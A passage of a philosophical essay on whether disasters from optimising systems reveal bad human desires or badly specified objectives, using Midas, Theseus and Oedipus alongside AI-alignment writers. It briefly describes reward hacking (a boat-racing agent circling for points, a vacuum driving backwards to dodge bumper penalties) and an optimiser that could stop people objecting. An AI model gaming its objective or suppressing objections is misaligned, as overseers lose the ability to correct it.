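# Are stated human desires good? What bad outcomes from optimising systems show about the desires behind them

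## Wishes that go wrong, and two ways to explain them

A desire is a state of mind that inclines a person to bring something about, usually because it looks good to them in some respect. Fulfilled desires sometimes end in disaster, and writers since antiquity have disagreed about where the fault lies. Some blame the desire itself. Others blame the words the person chose, a mistaken belief, or the way somebody else carried out the request. The older discussions concern prayers and curses, which a god might grant literally. Since 1960, writers have raised the same worry about machines. Artificial intelligence safety researchers commonly aim to build systems that do what people want, and the value of that aim depends partly on whether people want good things.

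### Three ancient cases

Midas, king of Phrygia, made a wish that left out a condition. The familiar version of his story comes from Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (translated by Brookes More, 1922). Midas entertains Silenus, the foster-father of the god Bacchus, for ten days and brings him home, and Bacchus lets the king choose a reward. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn at once to gold. Bacchus agrees, though the choice grieves him. Midas turns a twig, a stone and an apple to gold and is delighted. Then his servants lay a meal. The bread hardens in his hand, the meat turns to metal as he bites it, and the wine runs into his mouth as liquid gold. Starving and parched, he begs for release, and Bacchus sends him to wash the power off at the source of a river.

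In Euripides's *Hippolytus*, Theseus, king of Athens, acts on a false belief. His wife Phaedra falls in love with her stepson Hippolytus, who rejects her. She kills herself and leaves a letter accusing him of rape. The sea god Poseidon, Theseus's father, has promised to answer three of his prayers, and Theseus uses one to ask that his son die that day. The chorus begs him to take the prayer back, but he refuses. A bull comes out of a huge wave, and Hippolytus's horses bolt and drag him over the rocks. The goddess Artemis then tells Theseus that the letter was a lie.

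Oedipus made no mistake of either kind when he cursed his sons. In Euripides's *The Phoenician Women*, they lock him away to hide the scandal of his marriage to his mother, and he prays that they will divide the house with a sharp sword. In Sophocles's *Oedipus at Colonus*, he is a blind exile and curses again when his son Polyneices asks for help in taking Thebes from his brother. Polyneices, he says, drove him out of the city and left him to beg, and he would be dead if his daughters had not looked after him. He prays that Polyneices will kill the brother who exiled him and die by a kinsman's hand. In Euripides's play, the brothers kill each other in single combat before the walls of Thebes, as Oedipus intended. He forgot nothing when he cursed them, and Polyneices does not dispute the charges against him.

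The first two stories are less clean than their usual summaries. Ovid remarks that the gold tormented Midas no more than he deserved, and Midas confesses to having done wrong, which is an odd confession from a man whose only mistake lay in the wording. Afterwards he hates riches altogether and goes to live in the woods. As for Theseus, Artemis tells him that his ignorance absolves him of wickedness, though she blames him for cursing in haste, before he had proof or had consulted any seers. Hippolytus is less sure that the false belief explains everything. When Theseus wishes that his lips had never spoken the curse, his dying son replies that in such a rage he would have killed him anyway. It is also worth supposing that the letter had been true. Theseus would then have asked for the death of a guilty son, and many readers today would still call that a bad wish. (Hippolytus would not: earlier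 in the play he says that in his father's place he would have chosen death over banishment for such a son.)

### Two explanations and the terms they need

The faulty-execution view holds that the desire was good and the harm came from stating, measuring or pursuing it badly. The flawed-desire view holds that the harm came from the desire itself.

Midas looks like a case for the first view and Oedipus like a case for the second. A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine a better servant carrying out the wish. If Bacchus had read the request more sensibly and spared the bread and wine, Midas could have eaten and stayed rich. A more skilful avenger would only have killed Oedipus's sons sooner. Theseus falls somewhere between, because his desire depended on a mistaken belief that others could have corrected, though Poseidon was in no position to. Artemis says that Poseidon meant kindly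 and granted the prayer because he had promised to.

A *stated desire* is what a person says they want, in words, a vote, a survey answer or a written goal. An *acted-on preference* is what a person's choices suggest they want; economists call it a revealed preference. Midas's stated desire was for a touch that turned everything to gold, but when he reached for the bread he showed a preference for eating that he had not thought to mention. An *objective* is a quantity that someone sets a system to increase, or a condition they set it to bring about. An *optimiser* is any system that searches for the option that scores highest on an objective. Computer programs, firms, states and the wish-granting spirits of folk tales can all be optimisers.

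The distinction between wanting something for itself and wanting it only as a means also matters for nearly every dispute about these cases. Someone who drives across town to see a film wants the film for itself and the drive only as a means, and would happily skip the drive. If Midas wanted gold as a means to a pleasant life, then Bacchus's gift frustrated the desire that mattered, and nothing in the story counts against that desire. If he wanted gold for its own sake, he got exactly what he wanted and found that it was not worth having. Ovid does not settle which it was, though he does mention the king's "grasping mind". Two people can therefore agree on every event in the story and still disagree about whether Midas's desire was bad, because one means his desire for gold and the other means his desire for the life he hoped gold would bring.

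### Plato and Juvenal on answered prayers

The earliest extended treatments are Greek, and they come close to the flawed-desire view. In the third book of Plato's *Laws* (R. G. Bury's translation, 1926), an unnamed Athenian asks why an alliance of three Dorian states in southern Greece fell apart when its army should have been invincible. He catches himself admiring the army and thinking how much good it could have done in the right hands. People praise power, wealth and high birth, he says, because these let their owner realise most of his desires. He adds that everybody, from childhood to old age, desires that everything should happen as their own heart demands.

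The Athenian shows that this desire can be harmful by considering other people's prayers. A father often prays that the gods will refuse what his young and foolish son is asking for. A son with a sense of justice would likewise not join in the prayers of a father overcome by passion, as Theseus was when he cursed Hippolytus. Megillus, the Spartan in the conversation, concludes that nobody should pray for everything to follow his desire unless his desire follows his reason, and that individuals and states alike ought to pray for wisdom instead. In Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato's *Laws*, the Athenian adds that "the prayer of a fool is full of danger", since the fool is likely to get the opposite of what he desires. On this account, ignorance of the most important human interests ruined the Dorian kings, despite their courage and military skill.

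A granted prayer can produce the opposite of what a person desires only if the person desires something beyond the thing prayed for, presumably to live well. So the Athenian is criticising the request, not the deeper desire, and a defender of the faulty-execution view could accept that. In his example of Theseus, he goes further and complains that the father lacks any sense of right and justice. Better information about what would make Theseus happy would not give the father that sense.

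Another dialogue, the *Second Alcibiades* (titled *Alcibiades 2* in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation), discusses answered prayers at more length. It is attributed to Plato, but he may well not have written it. Lamb's notes mark several Greek phrases as un-Platonic, and one of them as evidence of a considerably later author. In the dialogue, Socrates meets Alcibiades, an ambitious young Athenian who is on his way to pray, and warns him against asking for great evils in the belief that they are good, giving Oedipus as an example. Alcibiades objects that Oedipus was mad, and that no one of sound mind would pray like that. Socrates partly agrees. He says that Oedipus spoke in anger and did not think he was asking for anything good, whereas most people who pray for evils think they are asking for a benefit.

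To show Alcibiades that he is one of them, Socrates imagines the god offering him power over Athens, then over all the Greeks, then over all of Europe. Alcibiades admits he would be overjoyed, but says he would not take the power if it cost him his life or if he were going to use it harmfully. So his desire for power has conditions that he would never have put into his prayer, much like Midas's desire for gold.

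Socrates then lists people who got what they asked for. A favourite of Archelaus, king of Macedon, murdered him because he thought being king would make him happy, but was himself murdered after three or four days on the throne. Athenian generals sought command and ended up exiled or dead. Parents prayed for children and then had wicked ones, or had good ones and lost them. Many such people, he says, soon take their prayers back. The list is weaker evidence than he supposes, because it mixes bad desires with bad luck. The assassin wanted something wicked, but the parents who lost good children had wanted something reasonable, and their grief doesn't show that they were wrong to want it.

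Another argument in the dialogue applies more directly to optimisers. Socrates imagines Alcibiades going to his guardian Pericles's house with a dagger, intending to kill him, but never being able to recognise him. Alcibiades would never strike, so ignorance is a good thing for someone with such a purpose. Socrates generalises that skill and knowledge mostly harm people who don't know what is best, and that the faster fortune carries such people towards wealth or strength, the greater their mistakes will be. Being bad at carrying out a bad desire therefore protects everyone. Explaining a disaster by faulty execution implies that the remedy is more competence, which is wrong if the desire was at fault.

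Socrates's preferred remedy is an old poet's prayer that asks Zeus to give people what is good whether or not they pray for it, and to keep away what is harmful even if they do. He says the Spartans pray in much the same way, asking only for the beautiful and the good. Alcibiades decides to put off his sacrifice until he has learned to tell good from evil. The prayer removes the risk of asking for the wrong thing by leaving the choice to Zeus, so it is safe only if Zeus knows what is good for people and wants them to have it.

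By the time Juvenal wrote *Satire 10* in Rome in the second century AD (translated by G. G. Ramsay, 1918), the thought was familiar enough to be used in satire. Juvenal begins by saying that few people can tell true blessings from their opposites, and that reason hardly ever directs what they want or fear. He says that compliant gods have destroyed whole households by giving the masters what they prayed for, and that some men have died because of their eloquence and others because of the strength they trusted in. His gods faithfully grant what people ask for, and he blames the people who pray.

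### The same worry about machines

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied this worry to computers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that people who give a task to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. One of his examples is a machine that plans for war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. Another is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. In a passage from his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), reproduced by Brain Pickings, Wiener compares "inexorable magic" with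 the inexorable machine and says that people using either must ask the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it works.

Wiener assumes in his warning that behind the badly chosen purpose there is a real one that would have been safe to pursue. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar assumption in what he calls the King Midas problem, the danger of giving a capable machine an objective that leaves out something people care about. Quanta Magazine's December 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* quotes his short version of the argument. Russell defines an entity as intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives. He argues that catastrophe then requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. The same column gives a small real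 example. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture connected it to a learning program that rewarded speed and penalised bumps on the front bumper. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper on the back to register a collision.

No one would call the programmer's wish for an undamaged sofa bad, so the case fits the faulty-execution view. But Russell borrows selectively from Ovid, keeping the missing condition and leaving out the deserved torment and the confession of wrongdoing. A perfect ability to specify preferences would not have helped Oedipus's sons, because their father specified his very well. Quanta Magazine opens with an old computer command called "DWIM", short for "Do What I Mean", which tried to guess what a user had intended by a mistyped instruction. Such a command helps when the words don't match the intention, but not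 when the intention itself is bad.

The column gives other reasons to doubt Russell's picture. One is that human intelligence develops together with human goals and values, so it is doubtful that anyone could insert goals into a generally intelligent system from outside. The column also reports a common objection to the proposal that machines should learn what people want by watching what they do. People often act against their own values, so a machine might learn the preferences they act on and miss the values.

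Brian Kateman, co-founder of a nonprofit that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, defended the flawed-desire explanation in a March 2024 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *The real AI nightmare*. He grants that work on making AI follow human intentions is probably good, but argues that people should be more afraid of AI that does what humans want: "The real danger is us." His first reason is that "what humans want" has no single meaning. An AI faithful to Vladimir Putin's or Kim Jong Un's idea of the best world would alarm most people, and someone with extreme prejudices may sincerely believe that killing those he considers deviant would benefit humanity. His second reason is the way humans treat farm animals, which an obedient AI would make more efficient. On this account, an AI that serves its designers perfectly is about as good or as dangerous as they are.

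Kateman's examples closely resemble Oedipus's curse, in that someone gets what they want and others are harmed. Most people will readily accept that such desires exist, but will attribute them to other people. The examples don't cover cases like Midas's, where the person who made the wish also suffers from it. A critic could therefore accept everything Kateman says about dictators and still hold that ordinary people's desires for their own lives are sound.

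## The argument from a bad outcome to a bad desire, premise by premise

Defenders of the flawed-desire view reason backwards, from a terrible result to the wish that led to it. In full, their argument has five premises:

1. The system pursued objective O.
2. O expressed what the people wanted, and not only what they said.
3. The system achieved O faithfully.
4. The outcome was bad.
5. A desire whose faithful satisfaction is bad is a flawed desire.

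Therefore the desire was flawed.

Together, the first three premises mean that people got what they wanted. The fourth is that the outcome was bad, and the fifth is that the desire is to blame. Anyone who accepts all five has to accept the conclusion, as long as "the outcome" means what satisfying the desire brought about and not everything that happened afterwards. A defender of the faulty-execution view must therefore reject at least one premise, and usually rejects the second.

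The argument matters for AI because better communication between people and AI systems would not solve the problem it raises. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, agrees that researchers should teach AI systems to understand what people mean by their instructions, but warns that intentions, "even if clearly expressed, may be faulty". People can intend things because they are misinformed or irrational, and sometimes they intend harm.

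### What the system did

Premise 1 is false if the harm came from something other than the pursuit of O. It is unclear whether this is true of the curse of Oedipus. In *The Phoenician Women*, his sons fear that the gods will fulfil the curse if they live together, so they agree that Polyneices will leave Thebes while Eteocles rules, and that they will change places every year. Eteocles then refuses to give up the throne, which leads to war. Their sister Antigone tells Oedipus that his curse killed them. A sceptic could answer that they would have died anyway because of Eteocles's love of power, in which case their deaths are no evidence about what happens when a god grants Oedipus's wishes.

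The same doubt arises with software. Gabriel mentions chatbots that ended up promoting abusive content after their makers let them talk freely with people online. Presumably none of the makers had chosen abuse as an objective, so the episode says little about what they wanted. (It may say more about the people who talked to the chatbots.)

Premise 3 requires that the system achieved O. The Athenian in Plato's *Laws* draws a lesson about desire from the fall of the Dorian alliance. But two of the alliance's three states soon wrecked their own constitutions, so their kings never got the lasting power they wanted. Their failure may reflect badly on their wisdom, but it cannot show what satisfying their desire would have been like.

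Achieving O can also cause harm that was not part of O. Oedipus asked for his sons' deaths, and in *The Phoenician Women* he learns that he has lost "three lives". His wife Jocasta had hurried to the battlefield to plead with her sons, and after they died she killed herself with a sword from one of the bodies. Oedipus had not asked for her death, so a critic who also counts it against his desire has to add that he should have foreseen it.

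### What the people wanted

Premise 2 is false whenever O matches what people said but not what they wanted. Gabriel gives the example of a software agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, collecting a high score without ever finishing the race. It achieved its objective, but its makers had wanted it to race.

Most cases are harder to interpret than this one. If people's words are an unreliable guide to what they want, we can look at what they do, but any observed behaviour is the best possible behaviour for many different goals. Gabriel points to this problem, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Midas might have turned the twig and the stone to gold because he wanted a comfortable life, because he loved gold for its own sake, or only to check whether the gift worked. Ovid says that he doubted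 his power at first.

The desire behind a bad instruction can be worse than the instruction, though writers who favour the faulty-execution view tend to assume it is better. Plato's Athenian, having caught himself admiring the Dorian army, asks what a well-organised army of that kind would have achieved. He answers that the Dorians would have kept their own freedom, ruled over anyone they chose, and done as they pleased among Greeks and foreigners alike, as would their children after them. An adviser asked for a strong army could simply have built one, but an adviser who understood the desire behind the request would have started planning conquests.

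When a whole society fails, the desires responsible may also belong to only some of its people. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper on AI and human values, defend an unusually strong version of the flawed-desire view. They argue that human preferences, even when coherent and locally legitimate, frequently drive societies towards dysfunction and collapse. They base this on earlier work in history and the social sciences, and one mechanism they cite is that elites keep building institutions that enrich themselves at the public's expense. This is good evidence that an elite's desires can ruin a country, but weak evidence against the desires of everyone else there, who were not getting what they wanted.

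### When people recoil from the result

Premise 4 relies on a standard for judging an outcome bad, and the obvious standards all create problems elsewhere in the argument. The difficulty is easy to miss because hardly anyone would deny that it is bad to starve at a table covered in gold.

The argument seems to fail whether the people who made the wish are horrified by the result or content with it. If they are horrified, they must have had other desires, which O left out and the result violated. O was then only part of what they wanted, so premise 2 seems to be false. This is the recoil objection. If they are content, the outcome is bad only by someone else's standard or by one that does not depend on desire, and they can fairly ask why they should accept that standard.

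The recoil objection is strong in the case of Midas, who plainly wanted to go on eating, but the same objection could be made about any horrifying result. If people's horror at a result is proof that they never really wanted it, then no such result could be evidence that a desire was bad. "What they really wanted" would come to mean "whatever would have turned out well", and the faulty-execution view would be true by definition. A defender of the flawed-desire view has three better replies than this one.

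A person can hold conflicting desires, one of them bad. Kazeev and Phan say that people's raw preferences often reproduce the failures they say they want to escape. For example, people say they want accurate information, but false stories spread faster online than true ones because people like their novelty and choose to share them. Someone appalled by the number of rumours that result may still have wanted to read and share each one. Their reaction comes from the desire for accurate information, and it does not prove that they had no desire for the rumours.

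This reply works, but it weakens the conclusion. It shows at most that one of the person's desires was flawed, and the recoil alone does not show which. A miser who gives a beggar money in a weak moment and later regrets it is also recoiling from something he wanted. His regret comes from the worse desire, but a critic must already have some way of ranking the two desires to say so.

Another reply is that the recoil can come too late to count as part of the original desire. When Midas is hungry at dinner and cannot eat, his dismay reveals something the wish left out, because he surely wanted to be able to eat when he made it. But his later hatred of all riches is a new attitude, since it would be odd to say he had secretly hated gold all along.

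A rough test of whether people wanted what they got is whether a warning would have changed their wish. Midas would presumably have listened if Bacchus had told him that his bread would turn to gold. Someone who would have ignored the warning, and regrets the wish only once it has come true, did want what they got. Later judgement isn't always wiser, though. Ovid says that Midas remained as foolish as ever after he turned against riches, and that Apollo gave him ass's ears for disputing a ruling that Apollo's lyre was better than Pan's pipes.

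The remaining reply is that a desire can be harmless when it is weak and ruinous when it is fully satisfied. Ordinary life limits most desires, because money runs out, other people object or appetites fade. A powerful optimiser can remove those limits. Suppose a farmer wants more rain in a dry summer, and *x* days of rain are worth 10*x* − *x*² to the farm. The first day adds 9, the fifth adds 1 and the sixth takes 1 away. After the tenth, the farm is worse off than if no rain had fallen. The farmer is right to want more rain on each of the first five mornings, but a system that controlled the weather and had "more rain" as its objective would flood the farm.

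A defender of the faulty-execution view will answer that the farmer wanted enough rain, and said "more" only because he was far from having enough. Gabriel similarly warns that even when a proxy is almost right, maximising it could be disastrous by the standard of the true objective. The defender's answer is convincing for the farmer, but some desires may have no level that counts as enough.

In *Politics*, Aristotle reports the view that money is worthless by nature, since a man can have plenty of it and still die of hunger. The example is Midas, whose wish he calls "insatiable". Aristotle himself distinguishes between two reasons for getting money. Someone running a household needs it to buy necessities, which sets a limit. Other people accumulate it simply to have more. He says this is because they are intent on living but not on living well, so their desire has no bounds. For such a person,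 "more" states the desire accurately, so a ruinous result can't be blamed on the wording.

### When nobody recoils

Some outcomes seem bad even though the people who wanted them are satisfied. In the Los Angeles Times, Brian Kateman gives the example of factory farming. He reports that large producers such as Tyson Foods have begun testing AI systems that feed animals, monitor their growth, and control their behaviour with sounds or electric shocks. Most people who eat the meat are not horrified. Kateman judges the result by the interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain, and admits that this standard might sometimes, or even often, conflict with what humans want.

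The people who are content may reply that this is only Kateman's standard. That reply is weak because the harm in his example falls on somebody else. Oedipus's approval of his own curse does not defend it, since Polyneices was the one who had to die. A critic can appeal to the victims' own aversion to what happens to them, and so does not need a standard independent of all desires. But the critic still needs a reason to count the victims, which is where Kateman and a contented meat-eater disagree.

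Cases without a victim are harder. Gabriel discusses a person who freely chooses to spend their life counting the blades of grass in a field, at the expense of their health and relationships. Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that reason requires people to choose worthwhile ends, and that counting grass is not one. Others deny that reason applies to ends. If the grass-counter is happy, calling the result bad for them requires a standard independent of their desires, and philosophers dispute whether one exists.

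A critic can make some progress without settling that dispute. Gabriel observes that people disagree less about well-being than about rationality, and that most accept some core elements, such as health, nutrition, shelter and social relationships. By almost any such list, a starving Midas is badly off. Gabriel also cautions against relying too much on contentment, citing the economist Amartya Sen. People who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation and want less than they otherwise would, so their lack of objection is weak evidence that their situation is good.

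One ancient proposal was to rely on a good judge. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the good person judges each case correctly and is a kind of "standard and measure" of what is noble and pleasant. He thinks most people go wrong because pleasure seems good to them even when it is not. But it is hard to identify the good person without already knowing what is good. Gabriel raises the same difficulty about machines that would learn right conduct by imitating a moral expert, since somebody has to choose the expert.

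The choice of standard can change the verdict. In the third book of Plato's *Laws*, the Athenian uses Theseus as an example of a father whose son ought not to join in his prayers. In a later book, while discussing the honour that children owe their parents, he lists the curses of Oedipus and Theseus among those the gods have heard, and adds that parents' curses are mighty against their children, "as they ought to be". Someone who ranked parental authority that highly could accept every fact about the deaths of Oedipus's sons and still reject premise 4.

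Kazeev and Phan try to avoid depending on anyone's approval. They want AI systems to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever local people prefer. On their view, an AI system should refuse to help with bribery even where people see it as an ordinary way of getting things done. They defend this partly with an external test of whether officials apply the rules predictably and to everyone alike. But they also say that their limits reflect what people aspire to when thinking about the AI they would want to deal with. If that is true, people who pay bribes also have a desire that counts against bribery, and the recoil objection applies again. It would be more accurate to say that these people act against their aspirations than that their desires as a whole are bad.

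### Good desires that end badly

Premise 5 is false as it stands. Aristotle remarks that wealth has ruined some people and courage has ruined others. If a soldier wants to be brave, becomes brave, and dies because of it, his desire has been faithfully satisfied and the result is bad. Few people would conclude that his desire to be brave was a bad one.

A bad desire can also have a good result by luck. Suppose that a spiteful man wants his rival to miss a ship. The rival misses it, and the ship sinks with everyone on board. Missing the ship saved the rival's life, but the spiteful man's desire was still a nasty one.

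Repairing the premise requires defining "flawed". A desire is bad in itself if the thing desired is bad whatever else happens, such as the suffering of an innocent person. A desire is bad in the circumstances if the thing desired is good or neutral, but getting it here and now does harm. For example, wanting to swim is fine in general, but wanting to swim in this river today may be bad because of a dangerous current. If the person could have known about the current, their judgement was also at fault; otherwise they were just unlucky.

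People can usually recognise a desire that is bad in itself before they see the result. Theseus's prayer for Hippolytus's death would have been no better if Poseidon had forgotten his promise and Hippolytus had lived to old age. The death makes this easier to see, but the prayer was bad because of what it asked for. If a desire is bad only in the circumstances, a bad result does count as evidence, though mainly about the circumstances.

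A defender of the flawed-desire view most needs a kind of desire that falls between these, one that looks good but regularly turns out badly. Aristotle mentions people ruined by their wealth or courage to explain why ethics can only reach conclusions that hold for the most part. Premise 5 could similarly say that a desire is flawed if satisfying it is bad for the most part, in the conditions in which people usually have it. That version is plausible and allows for the unlucky soldier, but it also means that a single disaster can't show that a desire is flawed.

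An optimiser that satisfies the same desire for millions of people would give much better evidence, because bad luck is unlikely to explain harm to all of them. But if every user suffers in the same way, the cause may be either something they all want or a mistake in the design they all use.

### Four questions to ask of a case

This report adds four questions that none of the writers above proposes. They are based on the points where the argument can fail, and each is meant to help decide whether a particular disaster counts against the desire or against how somebody carried it out.

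1. *Would the person accept a longer wording that removes the harm?* If so, the first wording was probably to blame. If removing the harm would leave nothing of the wish, the harm was in the desire.
2. *Do they still want the result after seeing it?* If not, it matters whether they are acting on a desire they had all along or on a new one.
3. *Whom does the result harm?* If it harms only the person who made the wish, their own reaction is useful evidence. If it harms others, that person's satisfaction proves very little.
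4. *Does the harm appear only at the extreme?* If so, it matters whether the person had an unspoken limit in mind or really wanted as much as possible.

Midas would accept a longer wording of his wish, such as "Whatever I touch, except food and drink", which would have let him eat without losing anything he cared about. He does not want the result once he has seen it, and his hunger shows that he wanted to be able to eat all along, though his wish left this out. At dinner the harm falls on him alone. It appears only when the power extends to everything, since turning a twig to gold hurts nobody. So far, this looks like faulty execution of what he wanted.

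With the longer wording, Midas would not starve, but his neighbours might. In Ovid, he happily turns ripe wheat to gold and imagines "everything of gold". If he had carried on through the fields of Phrygia, his people would have had no harvest. The gold might not have made him rich either because, as some people in Aristotle's *Politics* say, money is worth something only as long as its users agree that it is. If Midas would have stopped at a few rooms full of gold, his desire was fine and his words were careless. But if he would never have had enough, better wording would only have delayed the harm and moved it to other people.

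Theseus might well have accepted a condition such as "let my son die today if he is guilty", since he was certain of the guilt. The condition would have saved Hippolytus, but the prayer would still have been harmful, because a guilty son would have died. Theseus's reaction to the result reveals more about what he wanted. When a messenger reports that the horses have dragged Hippolytus over the rocks, Theseus says in Euripides's play that he was glad at first, but that now, out of respect for the gods and because Hippolytus is his son, he feels neither joy nor sorrow. He has the dying man brought in so that he can condemn him to his face. He wishes the prayer unsaid only after Artemis explains that the accusation was false.

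Artemis changes what Theseus believes about the outcome but not the outcome itself, so his horror is evidence of a mistake and not of a hidden wish to spare his son whatever he had done. His early gladness is no defence, because the result harms someone other than him. The harm also does not depend on pursuing the desire to an extreme, because fulfilling it once kills. On two of the four questions, the answers favour faulty execution if the fault was killing an innocent man, and a flawed desire if the fault was wanting to kill a son.

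A longer wording of Oedipus's curse would not prevent the bad outcome, because he is asking for his sons' deaths. In Sophocles, though, he tells Polyneices that he is calling on his curses so that his sons may learn to respect their parents. If respect was his aim, a milder penalty would have served it better, since his sons cannot learn respect once they are dead. But he also calls Polyneices the most evil of men, disowns him, and appeals to Justice to give the curses their force, so it is hard to imagine him accepting a milder one.

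Whether he still wants the result depends on the play. Sophocles's Oedipus dies before the battle and never sees the result. In *The Phoenician Women* he hears that his curse has killed his sons, and groans "My sons!" He is grieving, and perhaps regrets the curse, but he does not say that he takes it back. The result harms his sons, his wife and the daughters who survive. Whether the harm appears only at the extreme depends on how one describes his desire. If he wanted his sons to die, any success is terrible. If he wanted them to suffer for the way they had treated him, he could have started harmlessly with a hard lecture, and the curse took the same desire to its extreme.

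Oedipus is the clearest of the three cases for the flawed-desire view, but even his depends on what he had in mind. The deaths reveal less about the desires than they seem to. Theseus may have wanted justice and believed a lie, or he may have been so enraged that he wanted his son Hippolytus dead whatever the truth was. Hippolytus's death fits both explanations equally well. Hippolytus believes that Theseus would have killed him even without the curse, which shows how strong the rage was but not whether the truth would have calmed it. Choosing between the explanations requires knowing what else Theseus wanted that day, and whether proof of his son's innocence would have stopped him.

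## How a good intention can produce a bad outcome

Like Theseus's request to Poseidon, most requests mention only a small part of what the person wants. The technical case for the faulty-execution view starts from this fact. A powerful optimiser can cause a disaster by neglecting the rest, even if everything the person wanted was good.

### What a request leaves out

In *Specifying Desires*, the philosopher Delia Graff Fara (2012) argues that a report of someone's desire can be true without being complete. In her example, Fiona wants to catch a fish, but only an edible one big enough for a meal would satisfy her. Fara calls this the problem of underspecification. Standard theories of belief reports require the words after "believes" to give the exact content of the belief, but this rule fails for the words after "wants". Fiona's statement is true and reasonably worded, yet someone who helped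 her catch a poisoned minnow would have done what she said without giving her what she wanted.

Requests leave out conditions as well as details. Someone who plans in the morning to swim after work usually wants to swim only if they still feel like it by then. If they no longer do, staying at home does not frustrate the morning's desire, because its condition is not met. Derek Parfit described such desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". They are a problem for the standard view of desire, but Shaw (2019) argues in *Desire and Satisfaction* that separating several concepts of satisfaction solves it. Other desires do not have this condition. For example, a person can want to be remembered after death, when they will no longer want anything.

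This gives the faulty-execution view another reply about Midas. If he wanted the golden touch only for as long as he went on wanting it, then a gift he could not switch off was never quite what he wanted. This holds even if his later hatred of riches was a new attitude, and so no guide to what he had wanted when he made the wish.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue for a conclusion like Fara's without relying on intuitions about when people get what they want. They reject the principle that if a person wants something, then they have a desire which any way of its coming about would satisfy. Their example is Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She leaves it there. Their argument has three steps:

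1. If Millie had a desire that any milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would get her a drink of milk.
2. Millie does want to drink milk.
3. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes it is the only milk she can get.

So Millie wants to drink milk, but she has no desire that just any milk would satisfy. Grant and Phillips-Brown call desires like hers "ways-specific".

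A critic could deny the second step and say that Millie wants only fresh milk, and said "milk" because it was close enough. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone corrects Brigitte, she has to take back what she said, but Millie doesn't, because she can want both milk and fresh milk, just as a man who lives in the Marais also lives in Paris.

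Another critic could deny the third step by saying that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but her desire not to be sick stops her, much as Portia wants a Porsche but does not buy one because it would ruin her. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that the car appeals to Portia, whereas nothing about the spoiled milk appeals to Millie. They also give a case in which no other desire interferes. Trina wants a tree planted by tonight to hide her neighbour's plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*, and the only trees she can get are bonsais. She would not mind if somebody planted one, but she makes no effort to have it done because a bonsai would not hide the replica.

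The argument helps with the worry that the faulty-execution view is true by definition, because dispositions give evidence of what someone wants before the disaster happens. Anyone who watched Fiona fishing could have seen her throw back the minnows and learned that she didn't want them before she became ill.

A person's dispositions do not always show that the desire was blameless, though. Oedipus was disposed to bring about his sons' deaths in just the way they happened. Midas is harder to classify than he seems. A golden loaf cannot be eaten, but it is still gold, and he had recently been delighted with a golden apple. He is therefore more like Portia than Millie, since he wanted gold, possibly even in the shape of a loaf, and also wanted to eat.

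### A wish with no safe wording

Millie could repair her statement by adding the word "fresh", but with a more powerful helper, the repairs may never end. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Because the device does not understand English, the user holds up a photograph of the mother and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out at great speed.

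Forbidding explosions does not help much, because on the next attempt the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her to be alive, but also unhurt, not traumatised, and still in touch with her friends. They would let the family dog die to save her, but would prefer that it lived. Human rescuers do not need to be told all this, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. The device does not rule out such methods. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", since the device may violate any value that the user leaves out.

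The Outcome Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers away from nearly every future in which somebody presses the button. After the explosion, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it. The button doesn't solve the whole problem, even though it lets people object to outcomes they failed to foresee, because an optimiser can avoid complaints either by pleasing people or by preventing them from complaining. When nobody objects to what a powerful system has done, it is worth checking whether people are still able to object.

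In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay explaining that he had meant to show how complicated human values are. People had been citing the essay as proof that he had expected machines to have great difficulty understanding those values. He replied that this was never the point, and that the example contains no AI. The complexity matters for AI because somebody would have to get a machine to *want* everything people value, and a machine might be able to predict what people value and still want something else.

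Yudkowsky chose a desire that no reader would criticise, and his account of a safe genie depends on that choice. He describes a safe genie as one to which a person could say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", and also as one that shares all of the person's criteria for judging outcomes. These descriptions fit the same genie only if the person's criteria are good, and Oedipus's were not.

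### Goodhart's law

An omission may do no harm for years if nobody tries very hard to fulfil the request. Goodhart's law describes what happens when somebody does. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes the same problem in terms of desire, saying that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

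In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A basketball coach who chooses players by height could run into all four.

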